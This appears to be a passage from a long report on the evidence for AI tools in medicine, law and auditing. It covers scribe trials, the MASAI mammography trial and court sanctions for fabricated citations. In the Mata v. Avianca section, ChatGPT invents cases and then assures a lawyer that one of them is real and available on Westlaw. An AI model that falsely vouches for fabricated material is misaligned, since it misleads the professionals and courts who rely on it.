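In a second trial, at the University of Wisconsin, 66 clinicians received a scribe made by Abridge at one of three randomly chosen dates, and those still waiting served as the comparison. Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026) reports that burnout fell by 20%, time on notes by 21 minutes and work outside working hours by 30 minutes. The last figure is less reliable because converting the computer logs to a standard eight-hour day produced some false extremes, as Afshar and Baumann (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic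 Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*. When they left out the highest 3% of observations, the reduction in work outside hours shrank to about 11 minutes and could have been chance, while the reduction in time on notes was still about 20 minutes.

Doctors in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to. At UCLA, DAX users reported about as much relief from exhaustion as Nabla users, although DAX didn't clearly save them time. Perhaps a scribe helps in ways other than saving time, for example by letting a doctor look at the patient instead of the keyboard. Patients interviewed in Wisconsin did say their clinicians seemed more attentive.

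The study of five academic centres that found a small rise in billing also measured how much time AI scribes saved, comparing more than 1,800 clinicians who used them with 6,770 who did not. Its senior author, Rebecca Mishuris, thought the savings were too modest to explain the fall in burnout that earlier studies had reported, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. Work outside hours fell by only three minutes per eight-hour day, a difference that could have been due to chance, The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* reports. The researchers suggested that doctors were spending some of the saved time on other work, including checking notes for accuracy.

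Doctors tend to think AI scribes save them more time than logs record. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a pilot in which the most frequent users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, while most participants believed they were saving hours a week outside clinic. The two figures cover slightly different work and different groups of doctors, but the gap is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask doctors how much time AI saves them.

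Pooling the studies does not give a firmer answer. In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, the combined estimate for time spent on documentation ranged from a large saving to a moderate loss. Two products, Abridge and DAX, dominated the research on scribes.

Some good evidence supports AI scribes, but the benefit it shows is modest. If a manager adds two 20-minute appointments to a doctor's day because the doctor now has a scribe, those appointments take twice as much time as the Wisconsin clinicians saved on notes.

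After a successful trial, the Wisconsin health system expanded its AI scribe from 66 clinicians to 556. The number using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. Afshar and Baumann list these savings as a source of funding for the AI. Such an expansion can make the tool harder to refuse, because a clinician who dislikes it may no longer have a human scribe to go back to.

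### How accurate the notes are

The evidence on accuracy is more worrying. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of five staged primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher for every visit (University of Washington, *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians*, 2026), by as much as 23 points on a 50-point scale (epocrates, *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care*, 2026).

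That comparison probably makes the AI scribes look worse than they would in normal use, because the clinicians were writing from a recording rather than at the end of a full clinic, and doctors are supposed to correct an AI draft before they sign it. In an emergency department study described in *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, Abridge's notes on adults were about as good as those of human scribes. Its notes on children were worse, and doctors spent more time on notes with the AI than with a human scribe.

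Some mistakes are hard to spot because the AI scribe's note reads well. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test by Sebastian Fox and colleagues, who ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one staged visit, the clinician suggested a thumb splint, then changed their mind and chose a wrist brace. One scribe recorded that the clinician had applied the splint. In England, the patient body Healthwatch found scribes getting drug names and diagnoses wrong, according to Stanciuc's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026).

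How often this happens in ordinary practice is uncertain. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in the summer of 2024 in which 31 doctors rated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. They found significant errors in 19 of them, or about 5%. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would have to correct about one note daily. The true rate may have been higher, since the doctors could report only the errors they noticed.

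An AI scribe is safe if doctors catch its mistakes, but researchers have hardly studied whether doctors do. *From authoring to editing* points out that the published evidence does not show whether doctors review AI notes well, or even whether they review them at all. In the UCLA trial, doctors rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies, and the average answer was close to "occasionally". Researchers could test this better by planting known errors in draft notes from staged visits and counting how many the doctors removed. Scribes have been tested as a way to save effort, but without a study like this, their use for keeping accurate records remains unverified.

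### The strongest case: AI in breast screening

Mammography AI has much better evidence. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to either this standard reading or AI-supported reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The software, Transpara, estimated how likely each image was to show cancer. It sent most images to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

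The hardest question was how many cancers the screening would miss. The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* reported the final results in January 2026.

| Measure | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
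|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The large American studies of older mammography software found no similar result.

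ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the last row of the table as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. That goes further than the evidence. The rates that HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives work out at about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, and a difference of 11 could easily be chance. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported screening was no worse than two radiologists, and they did. The rise in cancers caught at screening is much less likely to be chance. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women who had them, though, and the trial has not shown that fewer women die.

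The result also applies only to one product used in one way. The trial tested Transpara as a replacement for some second readings, which is how a Swedish clinic could use it. In America, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so a clinic would be adding the software to that radiologist's work, which the trial did not test. Nor does the trial show that other companies' products work. By October 2023 the FDA had listed nearly 700 AI-enabled medical devices, about three quarters of them for radiology. When MASAI's final results came out, no other randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening had reported any.

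### Clinical chatbots: exam scores and patients

OpenEvidence, which had more than 700,000 monthly users by June 2026, announced in August 2025 that its AI had scored 100% on the US medical licensing exam, far above the passing score. But an exam question supplies all the relevant facts and has one right answer. In practice, a doctor has to decide what to ask the patient, what to tell the software and whether to believe its reply.

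In a 2024 trial in *JAMA Network Open*, Ethan Goh and colleagues found that physicians gained almost nothing from using an AI model that diagnosed written cases better than they did. The trial included 50 physicians. Those who could use GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. The physicians might have gained more from it with more practice using AI or better training.

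The best evidence from real patients concerns a different kind of tool. In 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues reported on 39,849 visits to clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an OpenAI-based assistant that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the assistant. Their patients did not clearly recover better. OpenAI helped run the study, so it was not fully independent. Penda also worked hard to persuade clinicians to act on the warnings.

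A doctor has to notice that she needs help before she uses OpenEvidence, whereas the Nairobi assistant identified when clinicians needed it. The published research on OpenEvidence is limited. Ryan Hurt and colleagues (2025) tried it on five primary care cases and found its answers clear and relevant, but the answers mostly supported what the doctor had already planned. The large *JAMA* study of October 2026 measured how much clinicians used the service, but no published trial appears to have measured whether their patients do better.

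This gap matters because OpenEvidence has given 270 million answers. If one in 10,000 led to a harmful decision, that would be 27,000 harmful decisions, and if one in 1,000 prevented a harmful decision, the service would have prevented 270,000. Nobody has the data to tell which guess is closer to the truth.

### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two main legal research companies, released AI research tools in late 2023. In this case, independent testing came quickly. In May 2024, Varun Magesh, Faiz Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale published the first version of *Hallucination-Free?*, which tested the tools on about 200 legal questions. LexisNexis's tool gave a false or wrongly sourced answer more than 17% of the time, and Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool did so about 33% of the time. Lawyers and journalists still quote these numbers, but the numbers describe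 the products as they were in early 2024.

AI tools did better in later tests. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared three specialised legal tools and ChatGPT with lawyers who worked without AI, again on about 200 questions. The AI tools scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. How much to worry about AI's errors depends partly on how often lawyers make errors too. But LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters did not take part, so the results are weak evidence about the tools that many firms buy.

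Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing how people use such tools. They had 127 law students do six realistic legal tasks, with or without AI. Students worked much faster with either of two AI tools. When they used Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers, their work contained about as few invented facts and cases as work done without AI. When they used o1-preview, a general OpenAI model that did not look up sources, it contained more. Practising lawyers might check their work more carefully than students, or less carefully when a filing is due soon.

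These results give lawyers a fair reason to use a good research tool, but its output still needs checking, because even a tool that is right more often than a lawyer can cite a case that doesn't exist. Courts have punished lawyers for filing such citations.

### Auditing: counting use instead of quality

Audit firms have tested whether their tools run properly, but have done much less to measure how the tools affect audits. The *Thematic Review* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates British auditors, looked at how the six largest firms approve automated tools, including AI and older software such as programs that scan accounting entries. All six firms tested tools before auditors used them, but none formally monitored how the tools affected audit quality. Firms did track how many teams used the most popular tools, mainly to manage licences, and one reported use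 against targets.

A tool can pass the firms' tests and still make audits worse. Suppose software correctly flags the 50 most unusual payments out of a million. If the auditors look only at those 50, they may miss fraud among the ordinary-looking payments they would once have sampled. The software has worked as designed, so only comparing whole audits could reveal the problem.

The FRC's evidence came from 2024, when firms mostly used generative AI for chatbots and other office help. By July 2026, some were using it to carry out audit procedures and write up the results, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026). FRC inspectors had seen little generative AI on the audits they examined in the past year, although AI that scores transactions or matches evidence was increasingly common. The FRC now plans to review how the largest firms control and monitor generative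 AI. The review comes fairly early, since the riskier uses do not yet seem routine.

Even a willing firm would find it hard to measure quality, because serious audit failures are rare and may take years to discover. But the FRC and the firms already grade samples of finished audits, so a firm could compare the grades of audits done with a tool to those of similar audits done without one.

Better testing would also make AI cheaper to use. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) tells firms to test each tool for each purpose, and says that auditors may need to review the output less if the tool has performed consistently well and staff know how to use it. A firm that skips the testing saves money once, but then either pays for more checking on every audit or takes the risk of not checking.

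### Who tests a tool where it is used?

Even a good trial elsewhere does not show that a tool works on a particular hospital's patients. The Epic sepsis model had missed most sepsis cases when outside researchers tested it in Michigan. Hospitals can run such tests themselves, but in Nong and colleagues' study, only 61% of those with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy locally. Only 44% had tested them for bias, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Among all American hospitals, including those without such models, about 40% were checking a model's accuracy and about 29% were checking for bias.

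Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models tested them more often than hospitals that got them from the supplier of their health record system. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger health systems also tested their models more often. A small rural hospital with a ready-made model may most need a local test, because its patients may differ most from those the supplier had in mind, but it has the fewest people to run one.

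These figures come from a 2023 survey, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, from the federal health technology office (ONC), reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their record system in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier, and that most evaluated it for accuracy and bias. Simplifying billing was one of the fastest-growing uses. Hospitals reported both sets of figures themselves, and "evaluated" could mean a careful study of every model or a quick look at one.

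A useful local test of an AI scribe can be too expensive for a small practice. Suppose one AI-drafted note in 200 contains a dangerous error. A clinic that reviews 100 notes has a 61% chance of finding no dangerous errors and might conclude that the scribe is safe. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, it would need to review about 600 notes. At five minutes each, that takes 50 hours and costs $7,500 if a doctor's time is worth $150 an hour. The same test would cost $1.50 per doctor in a health system with 5,000 doctors and $3,750 per doctor in a practice with two.

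### What regulators leave to the buyer

The FDA reviews software that analyses medical images, but the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several other kinds of software from its authority. These include administrative software and some programs that advise clinicians, provided the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. Companies therefore sell AI scribes and OpenEvidence without FDA approval. In January 2026 the agency published looser guidance on which advice tools it would regulate.

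The exemption relies on doctors to check the advice. That may be reasonable when doctors have time to read the sources, but it is a weak safeguard when their schedules are planned without time for this.

Most imaging AI reaches the market after its maker shows the FDA that it is substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, which rarely requires a trial of whether patients benefit. In England, 27 AI scribes were in use by August 2026 and none was regulated as a medical device, according to Stanciuc. No American agency approves legal research tools before lawyers use them. The FRC supervises how audit firms choose and manage their technology but does not approve each product.

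Voluntary schemes are meant to fill some of these gaps. In September 2025, the Joint Commission issued guidance it had written with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. The two organizations ask hospitals to put someone in charge of AI, tell patients about it where appropriate, protect their data and train staff. They also ask hospitals to look for risks and bias, keep monitoring a tool after they start using it, and report safety problems confidentially so that other hospitals can learn from them.

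The request to share safety problems could be the most valuable, since some record suppliers' contracts once barred hospitals from warning each other. But the guidance sets no minimum accuracy for a tool, and hospitals do not lose accreditation for ignoring it. A hospital could follow much of it by writing policies and holding training sessions, and still not know whether its AI scribe writes better notes than its doctors did.

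### Testing tools that keep changing

AI companies update their products faster than researchers can finish trials. The UCLA trial ended in January 2025, and its results appeared more than ten months later. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara. MASAI screened its last women three years before the final results came out. Some of this delay is unavoidable, because researchers must wait two years to count the cancers that appear in that time.

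A product can also change during a trial. Afshar and Baumann warn that a scribe may work differently in week 15 than in week 2, because the supplier can update it without telling the hospital. They therefore looked for sudden shifts in its use and in the time spent on notes over rolling two-week periods. The scribe's effect on burnout did not clearly change over the 24 weeks, but such a small trial could have missed a modest change.

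Old results may therefore understate what a current tool can do. The AI models of late 2026 are much better than those of early 2024, so it would be unfair to judge a new legal research tool by Stanford's numbers. But suppliers can abuse this argument by dismissing every bad result as a test of last year's version. If a supplier has no results for the new version, buyers don't know how well it works for their purposes, even if it is probably better than the old one.

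A more accurate tool does not always lead to more accurate work, because people may check it less. Suppose an AI scribe makes a serious error in 5% of notes and doctors catch 90% of these errors, so 0.5% of signed notes contain one. An update cuts the scribe's error rate to 1%, but doctors come to trust it and catch only 40% of its errors, so the share of signed notes with a serious error rises to 0.6%. These figures are invented, but only a test that includes the doctors could rule out such a result.

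Findings about people may also last longer than findings about software. How carefully a tired doctor reads a draft, or what her manager does with the time she saves, probably changes less from year to year than a scribe's error rate. Researchers could use slow, expensive trials to study people and faster tests to study the software. The Veterans Health Administration's method would suit the faster tests. A hospital group could keep a set of recorded visits and run them through its scribe after every update. The scribe would produce the notes in minutes, though somebody would still have to pay people to grade them.

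## What happens to lawyers who file AI output without checking it?

Lawyers have filed hundreds of documents containing fabricated citations, which are references to cases or quotations that an AI model invented. Anyone can look up whether a court case exists, whereas a doctor checking an AI scribe's note has to rely on her memory of the visit. Judges have fined some of these lawyers and suspended others or removed them from their cases, but they have not told lawyers to stop using AI.

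### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim because he had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel.

Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, normally worked in state courts. His firm had no Westlaw or LexisNexis account, and its subscription to the research service Fastcase gave him only limited access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before and assumed was "like a super search engine", as Judge Kevin Castel recounts in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023).

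Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. It gave him the argument without citing any cases. When he asked for some, and then for more, ChatGPT made them up.

Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could have checked them. He searched for one case, *Varghese*, and could not find it, but he told Castel that he had never imagined ChatGPT could invent a case.

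In March Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases, and in April Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got an extra week by saying he was on holiday, although Schwartz was the one away. He then swore to extracts that ChatGPT had also written. The extract from *Varghese* began as a lawsuit over one man's death and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and another extract cited itself as a precedent.

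Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. It replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. He first told the court that this answer had reassured him, but later said it had confirmed his suspicions.

The lawyers did not admit that the cases were fake until late May. On 22 June Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on both lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had told the truth earlier. The firm arranged training on AI and bought a larger Fastcase subscription.

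### How the penalties hardened

Castel relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which long predates ChatGPT. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and believes its legal positions are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. Because Castel had raised the matter himself, he had to find bad faith to impose sanctions. He wrote that sloppy research alone would have been merely unreasonable, but he found bad faith because Schwartz had ignored signs that the cases were fake and had misled the court.

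Two rulings in mid-2025 were sterner. In *Ayinde v Haringey*, the High Court in London dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on his client's research, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court referred lawyers from both cases to their regulators and warned that the worst offenders could face contempt proceedings or a police investigation.

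In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Alabama federal judge Anna Manasco removed three lawyers at the large firm Butler Snow from the case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the state bar. She reasoned that if fines and embarrassment were enough to deter lawyers, there would be fewer such cases to cite.

In 2026 Judge Sharion Aycock of the Northern District of Mississippi found fabricated citations in both sides' briefs in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over a lawyer's fees. Two out-of-state lawyers had written the briefs, one using AI for research and the other to draft. Two local lawyers had signed the briefs without reviewing them. Aycock wrote that relying on AI output without verifying it was enough by itself to support a finding of bad faith. Three years earlier, Castel had not considered Schwartz's carelessness alone to be enough.

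Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case and barred the two who had written the briefs from appearing in her district for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe. Both clients had to find new lawyers, and they had to wait longer for a result because she had already cancelled the trial.

Other courts were severe that year. In June the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. In October a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered his fabricated citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The judge had already ended the case as a sanction, which also penalizes the client.

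Typical fines have stayed small. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, found 158 American cases in which a court ordered a lawyer to pay money over AI errors. The median payment was $3,000, less than the penalty in *Mata*, although one Oregon case cost more than $110,000. The harsher penalties are mostly suspensions and removals, which are not entirely new. Colorado suspended a lawyer in November 2023 after he failed to report fake cases he had found in his own filing and then blamed an intern.

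Some judges remain lenient. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which a creditor's lawyer made sloppy citation errors. The majority only reminded the lawyer to take care, but Judge Hamilton dissented and wanted sanctions like those the court had recently imposed for fabricated citations.

### What signing a document commits a lawyer to

These rulings permit lawyers to use AI but make whoever signs a document responsible for checking it. Castel saw "nothing inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool. Aycock accepted that AI has immense benefits when lawyers use it prudently, but she called the signer's duty "absolute" and said lawyers could not delegate it to technology or to a colleague.

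Lawyers still have to check the output when they pay for a reputable product. In April 2026 a lawyer told the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, that he had used CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' AI tool for lawyers. Vaquill reports that the court saw a risk of errors even in tools from trusted legal technology companies.

Courts may sanction lawyers for fake citations without establishing whether AI produced them. In July the Eleventh Circuit ordered a lawyer who had cited two non-existent opinions to pay some of his opponent's legal fees, and referred him for possible discipline. He would not explain where the opinions came from, and the judges suspected AI but did not determine whether he had used it, according to Human Resources Director's *Lawyer's fake citations draw sanctions in retaliation appeal* (2026). Florida now requires anyone who signs a court filing to confirm that every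 authority in it exists and is accurately cited.

None of these rulings suggests that a lawyer can cite a case without confirming that it exists, but how much more she must check is less clear. Rule 11 requires only a reasonable inquiry, and under the American Bar Association's ethics opinion on AI, the right amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer might reasonably spend less time checking a summary from a tool that has performed well than one from a new chatbot.

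Lawyers can reduce the penalty by admitting the mistake quickly. Belanger (2025), in *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, reviewed 23 cases and reported that judges often called this the simplest way to avoid or soften a sanction. The correction has to be genuine, though. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that his quotations did not exist. He deleted the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place, and the court fined him $2,500.

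### Who gets caught

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps the main record of these cases in a database. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal discussed AI more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database had reached 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

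The database includes people who aren't lawyers and lawyers who weren't punished. When Vaquill downloaded it on 12 October, it contained 1,492 American cases, 885 involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in only 116 of the lawyers' cases, and some of the others ended in a warning.

British figures are smaller and use different definitions. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases by 28 October. *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 court cases that year. That count includes other misuses of AI, such as a police officer asking Microsoft's Copilot to write the most "tear-jerking" victim statement it could.

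*Mata* suggests that fabricated citations come from small firms using cheap general-purpose tools. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* tested this on 114 American cases involving lawyers, decided up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 65 were solo lawyers and 51 were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total.

This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all court documents small firms file, which Pfefferkorn does not estimate. If they file 90%, they are caught no more often per document than large firms. If they file 80%, they are caught 2.25 times as often. Large firms may also make as many mistakes but employ people who find them before filing. Small firms would then be caught more often because they lack people to check, not because they use AI more recklessly, which would support the idea that thin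 staffing causes these cases.

The evidence on which tools lawyers used is weaker still. Courts named a tool in only 34 of Pfefferkorn's cases, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. In Vaquill's larger and more recent count, 117 of the 587 cases involving lawyers had a named tool. About half of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model, while roughly 30 to 40 involved a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may lead simply because more lawyers use it. One of the lawyers in the Mississippi case, who worked alone, had used a program made for drafting legal documents.

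Cheap chatbots and understaffing seem to contribute to the problem, but lawyers with an expensive tool would still have to check its output. Large firms have had the problem too. Butler Snow had hundreds of lawyers, and two of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample had more than 1,000.

### Workload and employers as excuses

Many of the lawyers caught were probably short of time. Pfefferkorn draws on reporting by the news site 404 Media about lawyers who struggled with heavy caseloads, health problems and caring for relatives, in an industry under great pressure to use AI. But lack of time is a poor defence for signing a brief unread, because a lawyer who cannot check it can ask for more time or leave out the doubtful citation.

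An excuse about time came closest to succeeding in Delaware in November 2026. A federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief containing fabricated citations, and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The third, who was local counsel, was not fined. He said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for it anyway, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

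The local lawyers in Mississippi fared worse. Aycock removed them from the case, although they too apologised and said they had not known their colleagues were using AI. She called their situation "a prime example of the risk associated with serving as a rubber-stamp", 404 Media reports.

Courts have also stopped accepting ignorance of AI's faults as an excuse. Kathleen Wilson, one of the two lawyers who wrote the Mississippi briefs, said she had not known what a hallucinated case was. Aycock did not believe her, and quoted a February 2026 ruling in which the Fifth Circuit wrote that if ignorance was ever an excuse, "it is certainly no longer so". The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that a New York lawyer argued instead that 90% of his citations were accurate, but the court fined him $5,000 because the others included 23 fakes.

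No published order appears to describe a lawyer who blamed a firm's instruction to use AI. Firms that require AI probably also tell their staff to check its output, so the instruction would not excuse a lawyer who filed the output without checking it. In two cases, the firm's precautions seem to have protected the firm but not the individual. Judge Manasco did not sanction Butler Snow, which had warned its lawyers about AI. The firm whose AI subcommittee chair was fined had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and the court did not sanction that firm either.

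Under Rule 11, a firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations, as Schwartz's firm did. If courts excuse any firm with a written policy, a firm could avoid responsibility by telling its lawyers to check everything, even if its deadlines leave them no time to do it. A judge could look for this by asking how many hours the firm allowed for the brief.

### Do sanctions make lawyers check?

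In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit wrote that the growing problem of fabricated citations showed "no sign of abating", despite years of news stories, training and judicial warnings. Charlotin's quarterly count of cases then fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had recorded 117 for the fourth, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. The recent counts could still rise as he finds more decisions.

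Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. The timing gives this view some support, since the decline began before the Mississippi and Ninth Circuit rulings of June 2026 could have affected many filings. Earlier penalties may still have helped. Comparing lawyers with people representing themselves, who use many of the same AI models but have no licence to lose, could help separate the two explanations. If sanctions were the main cause, cases involving lawyers should have fallen faster. Robert's quarterly figures combine the two groups, so they don't allow this comparison.

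Sanctions did not always deter the people who received them. Wilson attended Aycock's hearing on 20 January 2026. In March she filed two more documents containing non-existent cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, which sanctioned her in April. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers implicated in more than one case, including one caught four times in 30 days.

A small fine may also cost less than checking. Suppose a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour and she needs an hour to read every case cited in a brief. If she doesn't read them, the brief may contain a serious citation error, and if it does, there is a one-in-two chance that a court notices and punishes her. The table shows her average loss per unchecked brief, using invented figures for the error rates and the cost of a suspension.

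| Chance of a serious error | Average loss if the penalty is a $3,000 fine | Average loss if a suspension costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $75 | $1,250 |
| 0.5% | $7.50 | $125 |

A lawyer who cared only about money would not spend $300 on reading the cases to avoid a typical fine. She would read them to avoid the suspension if the error rate were 5%, but not if a better AI model cut it to 0.5%. Courts would then need harsher penalties to get the same amount of checking. Most lawyers also care about their clients and their reputations, so they probably check more than she would.

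Confirming that a case exists takes much less work than reading it. Schwartz could have done it on a free website, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that the non-profit Free Law Project now offers free tools that compare AI's work with court records. A busy lawyer might run the quick check and skip the reading. This could help explain why *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) finds that courts now face false quotations and misstatements of law, which are harder to spot than invented cases.

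Sanctions do not seem to have slowed adoption much. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates, mostly law students, said they had used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Some lawyers may still avoid AI because of these cases, which would fit the ethical concerns that non-users raised in the State Bar of Texas survey. But courts sanction lawyers for filing unchecked output, so a lawyer can keep using AI if she checks her work. For a lawyer whose clients already expect prices based on AI use, the main effect of sanctions is extra checking time that she may be unable to bill for.

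Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, all things considered. Clio, which sells software to law firms, estimates in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* that about one in every 41,000 American court cases since January 2023 has produced a documented AI hallucination. That figure understates the risk for a lawyer who files AI output unread, because the 40 million cases it covers include many in which nobody used AI.

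The estimate also leaves out errors that nobody caught, and there could be many. In the Mississippi case, the lawyers on each side had good reason to look for mistakes in the other's briefs, but none of the four knew about the fake cases until Aycock pointed them out. Wilson's local colleague then had every citation in their side's filings checked. The review found a fake quotation and several misstatements of law in other documents, along with a second use of one of the invented cases.

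## Can a professional be found negligent for not using AI?

Courts have punished lawyers for using AI carelessly, but a professional might also be liable for refusing to use it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes English law for technology businesses, considered this in a July 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. It concluded that ordinary negligence law can sometimes require a professional to use AI.

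### The UK taskforce's test

Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce would ask whether "a reasonable professional of a comparable rank/specialism should have used AI" in the circumstances. To answer that, a court would look at guidance from professional bodies and hear expert witnesses on what competent professionals do. In *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), Clyde & Co expects the *Bolam* test to remain central, so a doctor who works without AI could still be protected if responsible colleagues support that decision and their reasons are logical.

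Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* lists the taskforce's three examples of professionals who might be liable:

- A radiologist does not use an AI system that is extremely effective at finding tumours and was available "at a reasonable cost".
- An auditor does not use AI to look for fraud in a business with so many similar transactions that people could not review them all.
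- A solicitor does not advise a client to consider AI-assisted software for reviewing a large volume of documents.

The radiologist example depends on whether "reasonable cost" covers only the licence fee or also the work of introducing and using the tool. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, notes that England's National Health Service (NHS) lists 29 compliance steps for introducing an AI tool, 20 of them legally required. Radiologists then have to deal with false alarms. In a survey of 65 radiologists about software that looks for bleeding in the brain (*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*), a third said the extra time spent on false alarms outweighed the benefits. An employed radiologist usually cannot buy such software herself, so a patient might have a better claim against the hospital.

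Auditors cannot realistically read every transaction, so they have long checked samples instead. A court would therefore have to decide whether AI software finds more fraud than sampling does. The evidence for that may be thin, because in 2024 the largest British audit firms were not formally monitoring how their tools affected audit quality.

The solicitor has the lightest duty, because he only has to mention the software and the client can turn it down. Kennedys' *Are we moving towards a duty on clinicians to adopt artificial intelligence* suggests that doctors could one day have a similar duty to tell patients about AI options. A doctor could meet that duty without using AI, though patients who hear about a tool may start asking for it.

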